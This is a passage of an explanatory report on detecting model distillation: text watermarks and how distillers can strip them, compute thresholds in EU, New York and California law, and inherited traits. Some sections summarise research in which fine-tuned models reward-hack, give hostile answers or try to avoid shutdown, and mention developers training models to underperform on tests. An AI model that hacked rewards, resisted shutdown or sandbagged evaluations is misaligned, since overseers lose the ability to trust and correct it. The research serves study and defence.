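A shared sentence has nearly the same probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. A teacher sentence is much more probable under the teacher than under the original student, and the reverse holds for a student sentence. A boosted sentence is about equally probable under the teacher and the original student, but distillation has changed its probability, usually by raising it. Liu and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.1 as negligible for shared sentences. For the other types, they choose the cutoff that separates the types most cleanly for each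 model and benchmark.

Liu and colleagues applied this to three public distilled models on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of sentences at each position. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of an answer. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student, they also dominated after about 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the student's starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could handle only about that much text and so gave the student little to draw on beyond that point.

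A student trained on R1's traces was analysed twice to test whether the method could identify its teacher, once with R1 as the supposed teacher and once with gpt-oss-120b. With gpt-oss-120b, the wrong teacher, teacher sentences became the least common type and student sentences were relatively frequent. This is encouraging, but the test compared only two candidates. A strong model uninvolved in the training may also give good reasoning a higher probability than a weak student originally did, so some teacher sentences will appear whichever model was the teacher.

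Unlike DistillDetect, this method needs the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders can't obtain for Claude or the GPT models allegedly used to train R1. Anthropic could apply it to a Qwen model if Alibaba had published both that model and the version it was trained from, but nobody without Claude's probabilities could repeat the calculation.

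## Marks planted in outputs before they are copied

A provider can plant a pattern in its model's text and later check whether a suspect model has learned it. Tests of grammar and token probabilities instead rely on patterns that the teacher model produces by accident. Because a secret random key determines the planted pattern, the provider can work out how often a model not trained on its text would match it by chance.

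### The green list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known watermark of this kind in 2023. Before the model picks each token, software combines the last few tokens with the secret key and uses the result to select part of the vocabulary, called the green list. The list holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, often a quarter, and changes with the preceding tokens. The software then raises the score of every green token by a constant δ. With δ = 3, each green token becomes about 20 times as likely relative to tokens not on the list.

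Suppose the text so far is "The walk home was long and", and the model gives "tiring" a probability of 50%, "cold" 40%, and all other words 10% combined. If "cold" is the only plausible word on the green list, the watermark raises its probability to about 93%. Readers don't notice the change because either word reads naturally.

To check a text, the provider needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at every position again and counts how many of the T tokens are green. If the count is g, the score is

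z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should have about 250 green ones. If a text of that length has 300, then z = 50/13.69, or about 3.65, a score that roughly one unmarked text in 7,600 would reach by chance. The same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a shorter text. A passage of 100 tokens with 30 green ones scores only 1.15, which about one unmarked passage in eight would reach by chance.

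Favouring green tokens distorts the model's writing a little. Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. The software computes a secret number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, again from the key and the preceding tokens, and picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for it. If "tiring" gets 0.6 and "cold" gets 0.8, their values are 0.36 and 0.57, so the software picks "cold". Averaged over all keys, it still picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The provider detects the mark because the tokens in marked text tend to have high secret numbers.

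If a watermark uses a single key, the same prompt always produces the same answer. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by switching randomly between two keys. Schemes of this type can do little to mark text where the model is nearly certain of the next token, because that token is almost always chosen whatever random number it is given.

### Radioactivity

Developers designed these watermarks to make text recognisable, but the marks also pass into models. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports a faint trace of the pattern in student models trained on watermarked text, and calls such text radioactive.

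The student picks up the mark because fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the teacher's choices. If "cold" often follows "long and" in the marked text, the student becomes more likely to write "cold" there too. It learns nothing about the green lists for combinations missing from that text, because each combination has its own unrelated list. The mark is therefore absent from most of the student's writing.

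Sander and colleagues dealt with this by running marked text from the teacher through the suspect model and recording the token it gave the highest probability at each position. This recreates the contexts in which a student would have learned the pattern, but it requires the suspect's weights. They counted each combination of tokens only once, because otherwise every repetition of the same green phrase would seem to be new evidence.

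In the main experiment, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights wrote about 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and the researchers fine-tuned another Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. When only 5% of the text was marked, the test for the mark gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵. The test was far stronger when the provider had saved its outputs, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ if a tenth of the saved text was in the student's training data. A provider that has already linked accounts to a laboratory would have such text in its logs.

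### Marks that a student learns more easily

A plain green list favours every green token equally, including unlikely ones that a student will hardly adopt. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling, which alters outputs to harm a student's training, so that it plants a mark instead. If the proxy student gives token v the probability q(v), and gives all the green tokens together the probability L, the adjustment to the teacher's score for v is proportional to

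q(v) × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q(v) × L for any other

With L = 0.6, a green token gets +0.20 if the proxy gives it a probability of 50%, but +0.004 if the probability is 1%. A token off the list with a probability of 30% gets −0.18. The teacher therefore concentrates the mark on tokens that the student was already fairly likely to use.

Xu and colleagues used a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights as the teacher and students with about 3 billion. On GSM8K, at the same teacher accuracy, the method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for a plain green list. That is still weak evidence for accusing a company, since a provider that tested 100 innocent models at that threshold would expect to flag about one.

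The mark can also make the teacher less accurate. In a further test, the researchers chose a strength at which the teacher solved only 52% of these school-level problems, which no provider would accept for its paying customers. They suggest marking only the answers to suspicious accounts. Marking those answers, instead of closing the accounts, might later let the provider show that somebody trained on them. But the distiller would probably mix marked text with unmarked text from other accounts, and detection got worse as the marked share fell.

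te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the mark into the teacher's weights. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. They trained three secretly chosen experts to favour a fixed green list. To check a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model to find where those experts would have acted, then counts the green tokens that follow.

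The mark was designed for stolen weights, but one experiment tests ordinary distillation. Two marked teachers, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each continued 40,000 passages of web text, and a separate Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on each teacher's continuations. The detector flagged 79.2% of the texts written by OLMoE's student and 81.1% of those written by DeepSeek's. It flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of the texts written by control students of the unmarked teachers.

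These figures are shares of individual texts, so testing several texts from one suspect should give a clearer answer than testing one. The errors may cluster, though, because the green list never changes and an innocent model might happen to use the words on it often. The rate of false alarms also depends on which innocent texts are used to set the threshold. A threshold based only on the unmarked OLMoE model's writing flagged 4.7% of human texts instead of the intended 1%. The researchers therefore used four sources of innocent text and kept the strictest threshold.

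### Testing a suspect through its API

None of this helps much when the suspect is itself a closed model that returns only text. In 2024, Sander and colleagues proposed a test for that case that counts marked tokens in text the suspect generates, but the contexts that carry the mark seldom recur there. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that does much better.

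The test relies on how fine-tuning changes a student's weights. Fine-tuning on traces moves the weights in a direction that reflects the task, and if the traces are marked, it also moves them slightly in a second direction that depends on the key. An investigator with only API access can't see the weights, so the test estimates this second direction from text.

The investigator sends the suspect about 1,900 prompts and runs the answers through a small, unmarked model called the probe. For each answer, the investigator computes how the probe's weights would have to change to make that answer more probable, then averages these changes to get the suspect's direction. The provider does the same for each key, using text that the teacher generates under the real key and under 999 decoy keys never used for customers. After removing the directions that 43 ordinary public models share, the investigator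 ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 1/1,000.

Chen and Du's p-value for a suspect had the same form, but they had to train a new model for every comparison. Here each comparison uses a key instead. Chang and colleagues estimate that preparing all 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one GPU, and the provider can reuse them for every suspect.

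They tested 24 kinds of student, with up to 8.2 billion weights, and trained 50 of each on mathematical reasoning generated by a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights. The table shows the share of these 1,200 students that each test detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The window is the number of preceding tokens that, with the key, determine the secret numbers.

| Window | New test | 2024 test |
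|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

Chang and colleagues say the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so students that escape detection also lose the benefit of distillation. That fits the smallest students, some of which could barely solve any problems, but not Qwen3-8B-Base. After distillation with the three-token mark, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of GSM8K problems, yet the test caught only 24% of its copies. Perhaps it was already good at mathematics and learned little from the teacher.

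The false-alarm rate holds on average over randomly drawn keys, but a provider uses the same key for every suspect. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of the innocent cases, while the worst of 1,000 keys flagged between 23% and 26%. By chance alone, the worst key should have flagged only about 13.5%. A provider can reduce this risk by trying its key on models it knows are innocent. In one control, Chang and colleagues trained 50 students on unmarked text from the same teacher, and the test flagged none of them. With only 50 students, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

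### What weakens the mark

The main objection to this approach comes from *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that a distiller could remove the inherited mark while the student kept what it had learned. The distiller could either rewrite the text before training on it or counteract the mark in the finished student's output. The second method preserved more of the student's learning and needed little extra computation.

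A developer may also weaken the mark without meaning to. If R1's cold-start traces had come from a watermarked teacher, DeepSeek could have replaced many of the marked word choices when it rewrote the traces for readability.

Later training can have the same effect. The next table gives detection rates from *Watermark Basins* at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a detection rate of 1% is no better than chance. Every student was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on marked mathematical traces.

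| Condition | One-token window | Three-token window |
|---|---|---|
| No later change | 100% | 95% |
| Compression to 8-bit weights | 100% | 99% |
| RL on GSM8K problems | 100% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on unmarked multilingual mathematics | 16% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning on unmarked code and science reasoning | 1% | 1% |
| Testing with GSM8K questions | 14% | 10% |
| Testing with ordinary chat | 1% | 1% |

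The extra fine-tuning on code and science did little harm to the students' performance. Those with the one-token mark scored 4.8 points higher on GSM8K afterwards and about a point lower on MATH-500. A laboratory that distilled mathematics from Claude and then continued its normal training could therefore pass this test without trying to.

RL on GSM8K hardly tested the mark, because it moved the students' weights only about 1% as far as the fine-tuning on code and science did.

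Detection also depends on how much of the training text is marked. With the three-token window, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces carried the mark, and it identified more than nine in ten students only once that share reached about 75%.

Chang and colleagues' best reply to the objection is that the mark often remains in the weights after it has faded from the text. After the fine-tuning on code and science, the 2024 test for open weights still detected 82% of students with the one-token window and 95% with the three-token window. The test used the exact traces the students had trained on, which a provider would have only if it had saved them and knew which account had received them. Chang and colleagues found that a similar remnant of the mark stayed in the weights after they rewrote the traces. This reply works best against laboratories that publish their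 weights.

A distiller without the key can't be sure that the mark is gone, but this uncertainty may not deter a laboratory that would rewrite or extend its training data anyway.

### How planted marks compare with later tests

A planted mark largely avoids DistillDetect's problem with thresholds and SCOUT's problem with resemblances that existed before distillation. A model that wasn't trained on the marked outputs would match the planted key better than 999 other random keys only by chance, even if its writing closely resembles Claude's.

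The guarantee holds only if the provider chooses its key before it looks at the suspect model. A provider that chose afterward from 1,000 keys could always pick the one that ranks first. The provider holds the key and is usually also the accuser, so a court would want proof of when the provider chose the key and, preferably, an independent expert to run the test.

A match also doesn't show whether the marked text reached the student directly or through a data vendor, the web or another model. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that even a press release written by a person could carry the mark if Claude translated it or cleaned it up. A strong match through an API does make accidental contact less likely, because that test didn't detect small shares of marked text.

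The biggest limitation is timing. As Jang and colleagues observe, a provider has to plant the mark while it controls the model, and the mark can't protect text that someone has already collected. A watermark introduced in 2026 can't show whether DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. Tests of style and probability still work on old models if the teacher or its text is available.

A provider also cannot pass a mark to a student model through hidden reasoning. The visible summary and answer can carry a mark, but if the distiller has its own model expand them into full traces, the student would train mostly on that model's words. Using Claude only as a grader also passes no mark to the student.

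### Who marks text today

No major provider is known to mark its text to catch distillation. Anthropic marks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Google also uses in Gemini. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the EU's AI Act as the reason and doesn't mention distillation. Meta comes closest, since its researchers promote TextSeal partly as protection against distillation. Chang and colleagues, also at Meta, list TextSeal among deployed systems but don't say where Meta uses it.

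So many companies are adding marks at once because of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the date the Act's transparency duties began. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Anthropic says about 190 organisations have signed the code, including several other major developers.

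Claude's mark could still help to identify a student. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Chang and colleagues' test detected every student of a teacher marked with SynthID when the window was one token, and 96% when it was three. Anthropic says its version uses "a few words that come before", so the three-token result is probably more relevant. It also says that code generally carries less of the mark than other writing, because so much of it has to be exact. This limits the mark's usefulness here, since coding sessions are among the material that Chinese laboratories allegedly collected.

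Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the API and the cloud services that resell Claude among the places where the mark applies. Text from some older models may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the sampling settings. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, independent researchers and some other organisations, but it checks pieces of text and does not test whether a model learned from Claude.

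Anthropic has not published a test that uses the mark to check a suspected student model. In September it gave dated totals for campaigns that ran from March to July 2026. It began marking new models in August and older ones afterwards, so the text counted in those totals almost certainly doesn't carry the mark.

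## Why distilled models escape rules tied to training

The European Union, California and New York impose extra safety duties on developers whose models took a very large amount of computation to train. Some safety researchers look at the kind of training instead, and worry less about a model that has never gone through reinforcement learning. Both approaches are based only on the model's own training, but a distilled student also benefits from its teacher's training.

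### What counts towards the EU threshold

Regulators measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

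Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the total includes all computation that directly updates the model's weights. If a developer trains on private synthetic data (text that a model wrote), it also counts the computation used to generate that text, including any discarded responses. If it builds on existing weights, it adds the computation used to train those weights. But it does not have to count the computation used to train a "parent model" for distillation.

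A model built from another model's weights therefore inherits all of the original's training compute, while a model trained on another model's outputs inherits only the compute used to generate them. If the outputs are public, even that compute isn't counted, because the Commission thinks public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

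Many distillers start from another company's open-weight model, as the s1 team did. Under the guidelines, they take on a provider's duties only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

Distillation uses far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on about 4.3 billion tokens, which takes roughly 8×10²⁰ FLOP per pass. Alibaba had used about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP to train the original on 18 trillion tokens, so each pass added about 1/4,000 of the original compute. Yet the resulting model was far better at contest mathematics than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The Commission could still treat this as a significant change because the one-third test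 is only indicative, but a developer who relied on the test would conclude that it had no duties.

### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The final text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model." California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same threshold and counts the same kinds of training.

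Neither law mentions the training of a teacher or the computation used to generate training data. A regulator might argue that the teacher is a "preceding foundation model", but the distiller fine-tunes the student, not the teacher.

An earlier version of New York's legislation also covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The State Senate's earlier text defined knowledge distillation to include supervised training on a larger model's output, so training on answers bought through an API would have qualified.

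Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repeals the article containing that clause, and the replacement has no clause on distilled models. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the old clause will never apply to anyone.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also reports that the heavier duties now fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The earlier version used spending on compute instead. To qualify, a company must also have trained, or started training, a model above the compute threshold. It must then publish a safety framework, but the framework covers only its frontier models, so a distilled student below the threshold falls outside it.

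### Working out the total

A model needs about two operations per active parameter to generate a token, and about six to train on a token. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, which in some designs are a small fraction of its total weights.

Suppose a developer pretrains a student model with 3×10¹⁰ active parameters, using 4×10²⁴ FLOP to teach it to predict text. A closed teacher model with 10¹¹ active parameters then writes 10⁹ tokens of reasoning, and the developer fine-tunes the student on them for one pass. Training the teacher took 3×10²⁶ FLOP.

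| Computation | FLOP | EU AI Act | New York and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 4×10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the examples (2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹) | 2×10²⁰ | Counts if the text is private | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning the student (6 × 3×10¹⁰ × 10⁹) | 1.8×10²⁰ | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher | 3×10²⁶ | Excluded | Not mentioned |

Without the last row, the total is 4.0004×10²⁴ FLOP, which is 40% of the EU threshold and 4% of the American one. Distillation accounts for about 0.01% of that total. With the last row, the total is 3.04×10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times the EU threshold and three times the American one.

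Changing the assumptions about the data makes little difference. If the developer threw away as many responses as the s1 team did, the teacher would have to write about 59 times as much text, but this would add only 0.3% to the student's pretraining compute. The teacher would have to write 30 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP through the writing alone. Later RL could add more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts the share of R1's compute that went into training after the base model at about 20%. At that share, the student's total would rise to 5×10²⁴ FLOP.

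DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, so R1 was probably well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP whether or not OpenAI's text contributed to it. Distillation can't keep a much larger model below the threshold if the developer's own pretraining already exceeds it. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, for instance, took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP.

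New York's abandoned clause probably wouldn't have covered the student in the example either. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At that rate, writing the examples and fine-tuning the student on them would cost under $300. DeepSeek's reported costs suggest that pretraining the student might cost about $7 million, but the clause could have covered it only if that pretraining counted as part of the distillation.

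### Why the teacher's training is left out

There are good reasons not to count all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's. If the s1 team had to include all of Gemini's, their small model would appear to have taken as much compute to train as Gemini itself, and so would every other model trained on a few of Gemini's answers.

A fair rule would count toward the student's total whatever part of the teacher's training compute the student benefited from, but nobody knows how to measure that. Erben and colleagues point out that even a measured improvement in the student can't be converted into an amount of the teacher's compute. They mention UltraFeedback, a public training dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute. The student's developer often can't calculate the compute used to generate the text either, because the teacher ran on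 someone else's servers and the provider doesn't disclose the model's size.

Erben and colleagues would not count reusable synthetic text, though they acknowledge that the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the things to count. They would include distillation that uses the teacher's probabilities during the student's training. Distillation from text, the usual kind through an API, would therefore not be counted.

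*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting teacher models used in distillation, and cites the Commission's draft guidelines as taking the same approach. The final guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. This is defensible as an accounting rule, but it makes a low compute total a much weaker indicator of a distilled model's abilities than of those of a model trained on human text.

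Erben and colleagues give an example of how much a model's ability can improve with little extra compute. Training a model with 1.3 billion weights on good synthetic data raised its score on GSM8K from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. They add that small models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so a narrow gain like this doesn't show general ability.

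In the EU, a distilled student escapes the automatic duty to notify, but the Commission can still regulate it once someone has noticed what it can do. Training compute only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. New York's final text gives its new office no comparable power to classify a model by ability.

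The EU threshold may change. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission planned to review it this year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The July amendments summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) don't include a new figure. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but this would move the student in the example from 40% of the threshold to 4%.

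### Arguments from the absence of reinforcement learning

Outcome-based RL rewards a model for its result, regardless of how the model reached it. If a coding model can pass a test by recognising it and printing the expected answer, RL makes that behaviour more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many also worry that RL on long tasks could teach a model to deceive the people who check its work, because deception is sometimes rewarded. Imitation offers no reward to exploit, so a developer might argue that a model trained only with pretraining and SFT is less risky in this respect.

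In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered whether models that only predict text could be safer than agents trained by RL. They also pointed out that a model that accurately predicts what a dangerous AI would write will itself write dangerous text, a weakness that applies directly to distillation.

DeepSeek trained its distilled Qwen model with SFT and no RL, so the model would pass a check for RL that covered only its own training history. But the reasoning examples it learned from came from a version of R1 that had been through RL, and DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers.

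Keeping only correct answers is itself a simple form of selection by outcome. Suppose a model attempts a problem and gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the most basic form of RL, each attempt y changes the weights in the direction

r(y) ∇ log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the attempt, and ∇ marks the change in the weights that raises it fastest. Wrong attempts contribute nothing, so the update is the same as fine-tuning on the correct ones. In distillation the teacher writes the attempts, but the student still learns only from those that earned the reward. If a teacher's trick gets the right answer, the filter keeps the trick.

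Javaheri and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much of RL's effect can pass through text. SFT on traces from an RL-trained teacher improved a small Qwen model's mathematics 86% as much as direct RL did, and a small Llama model's about half as much. Some of these gains may come from practice with the question format, which a teacher without RL could also have provided. Javaheri and colleagues also warn that results about RL on some Qwen models don't carry over to other families, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

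In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad habits can be passed on through imitation, as useful skills can. They wrote about a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting flawed scoring methods on harmless tasks, then fine-tuned several models on them without any RL. The models then exploited scoring methods in new settings, and GPT-4.1 sometimes gave hostile answers or tried to avoid being shut down. This shows that imitation can instil reward hacking, but not how often ordinary distillation would, because every example in the dataset was a hack, while a distiller's collection might contain very few.

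A few may be enough if RL follows. Javaheri and colleagues explain that SFT tends to make a student cover its teacher's whole range of behaviour, including rare behaviour, while RL concentrates on whatever earns rewards. If cheating earns a reward, RL will start reinforcing it far sooner in a student that cheats in 1% of its attempts at a coding problem than in one that cheats once in 100,000.

The argument from the absence of RL still has some force, because a student model trained only by imitation hasn't had the chance to discover new exploits or to learn by trial and error how to get past its own developer's monitoring. But a developer can use the argument only if it knows where the training text came from. The argument may not apply even to a base model, since recent web pages presumably contain text from models trained with a lot of RL.

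Arguments about readable reasoning have a similar weakness. A student model's developer could truthfully say that it never penalised the model's reasoning, much as OpenAI said of o1. But the student would still have learned to write presentable reasoning if the developer had trained it on traces that people or models had rewritten to read well, as in R1's cold start.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

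In the cases so far, a careful developer could in principle find the inherited behaviour in the training examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also inherit a preference that isn't visible in the examples. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any response that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

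A more serious trait also passed to the student in this way. The researchers used a version of GPT-4.1 that gave harmful advice after training on insecure code, and again had it write only numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of a set of open questions, compared with less than 1% for control students. Reasoning traces on school mathematics problems also passed the trait on, even after the researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that looked harmful.

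The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different models. Training Qwen on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not increase its preference for owls. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and reportedly share the same initial weights.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Here is a simplified version. The teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a little training moves the teacher's weights by a small step d. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. Let J be the matrix that describes how those outputs change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, and one training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by αJᵀJd, where α is a small positive number. The overlap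 between the two movements is

d · (αJᵀJd) = α‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. The inputs don't have to concern owls. The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because the same change in outputs may then correspond to a different change in weights.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced most of the trait's transfer to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the loss largely stopped the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. A distiller that rewrites its data might therefore remove a hidden trait by accident.

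These results are fairly reassuring about the disputed cases. Claude and Qwen have different designs and starting weights, so a hidden quirk of Claude's is unlikely to reach Qwen through mathematics problems. The results are more worrying for companies that distil their own models. R1 learned from R1-Zero's traces, and both started from V3-Base. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest effect when teacher and student shared a starting model, although human and machine rewriting of the traces may have weakened it in R1's case. Any student model can still imitate habits that are visible in the text.

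### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic said in its February statement that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore spread without them. The claim about safeguards is partly true by definition, because many of Anthropic's protections are separate programs that screen requests and monitor accounts, and training another model on Claude's text cannot reproduce them.

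Claude also refuses some requests because of its own training. A student model could learn to do the same from Claude's refusals, but a collection of solutions to mathematics and programming problems will contain few refusals, and a filter for correct answers will remove those. A distiller who wants particular restraints can ask for them, as DeepSeek allegedly did with politically sensitive questions.

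The best evidence that distillation weakens safeguards concerns the ones the student model had beforehand. DeepSeek built its largest distilled model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that the distilled version was less safe than the original Llama model. Training on R1's traces taught it to reason but also weakened its refusals.

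*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more willing to help with harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data. Further training therefore commonly weakens a model's refusals, even when the data doesn't come from a reasoning model. A developer can add refusal examples later, so a distilled model's safety depends a good deal on what its developer does after distillation.

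Refusals can prevent a distiller from directly copying dangerous knowledge, but general skills are much harder to withhold. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the distiller has no explanation to train on. Fable 5's refusal to answer a rival's cybersecurity questions reportedly had this effect. But a student model that learns from Claude to debug large programs will also be better at finding security holes in them, even if none of the training examples look dangerous. Javaheri and colleagues share the concern about powerful models without guardrails, but their experiments measure only mathematics, so they can't show how far such skills transfer.

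The original safeguards are also far from complete. In its September report, Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage of its operations against targets in Ukrainian and European governments. Claude's refusals did not prevent this, but Anthropic says it disrupted the activity. It could not have done so if the group had been running an open-weight distilled model on its own computers. Losing this ability to intervene seems more serious than losing the refusals, and it would be lost with any equally capable open-weight model, distilled or not.

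### When lineage says something about risk

Two models with identical weights are equally dangerous, whatever their histories, and this is the best argument for judging only the finished model. On this view, training compute was always a stand-in for ability, and regulators should simply test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. This seems right for abilities that a test can measure well. The danger from a model's hacking ability depends on how well it can hack, whether or not it learned from a strong teacher.

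Tests also have limits. Erben and colleagues note that a developer can run them only after building the model, but can estimate compute in advance. Testers may also fail to draw out an ability the model has, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose. Compute remains useful to regulators who want early warning, but a student's compute gives them much less warning than its teacher's.

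Knowing a model's lineage is most useful for predicting behaviour that is too rare for tests to find. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations with a model that has the flaw would miss it about 90% of the time. If the model's teacher had the flaw and both started from the same weights, we might put the chance that the student has it at 20% before testing and about 18% after a clean test. For a model with no such teacher, we might start at 1% and end at about 0.9%, so we should still be far more worried about the first model.

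Judging a distilled model's danger by its lineage requires specific knowledge of the teacher and of how the student learned from it. "Distilled from Claude" could describe a Qwen model trained on millions of Claude's programming sessions, or one whose developer used Claude to grade a few thousand answers. The first model has had ample opportunity to learn Claude's skills and visible habits, but the second may have learned almost nothing from Claude, so its lineage would be a poor reason to treat it as dangerous.

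## Whether tracking a model's descent can repair those rules

Rules about training could cover distilled models if regulators knew which teachers each model had learned from. The developer of a model distilled from a very large teacher might then have the same duties as the teacher's developer, and a developer who cited the absence of RL in its model's training would have to say whether the teacher had undergone any. Developers of the most open models already publish much of this information, but the laboratories accused of covert distillation, which such rules would most need to cover, publish very little of it.

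### What public records contain

Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth to trace models' ancestry through public documents. It runs on Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. ModSleuth collects the technical reports, dataset descriptions and training code for a model. It lists every model and dataset mentioned in them and works out which names refer to the same thing, since a model may appear as "Olmo 3 32B" in a paper but under an exact version name in the code. It then records each dependency with the passage that supports it, and repeats the search for every ancestor it finds.

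They ran ModSleuth on Olmo 3, DR Tulu, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, all of which are well documented. They had hoped to compare its results with lists made by hand, but many hours of work on a single model didn't produce a reasonably complete list, so they had a second model check each dependency against the sources. ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that passed this check, more than three times as many as the best general-purpose AI tool they tried. The total includes datasets, and also benchmarks that developers used only for testing. The longest chains had eight steps, and one version of Olmo 3 had 409 known ancestors. Claude models did both the searching and the checking, so some errors may have got past both.

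A wider count of 1,654 dependencies adds links that ModSleuth found while tracing related models. Only 28 of these dependencies involved one model starting from another's weights. Another 350 involved preparing training data, for instance by having a model write, rewrite or filter it. A register of copied weights would therefore miss most of the ways one model shapes another.

The records are also scattered. About two thirds of the links ModSleuth found had support in only one kind of source, and nearly a quarter appeared only in training code. A law that required developers to fill in a short public form would probably miss many of these links.

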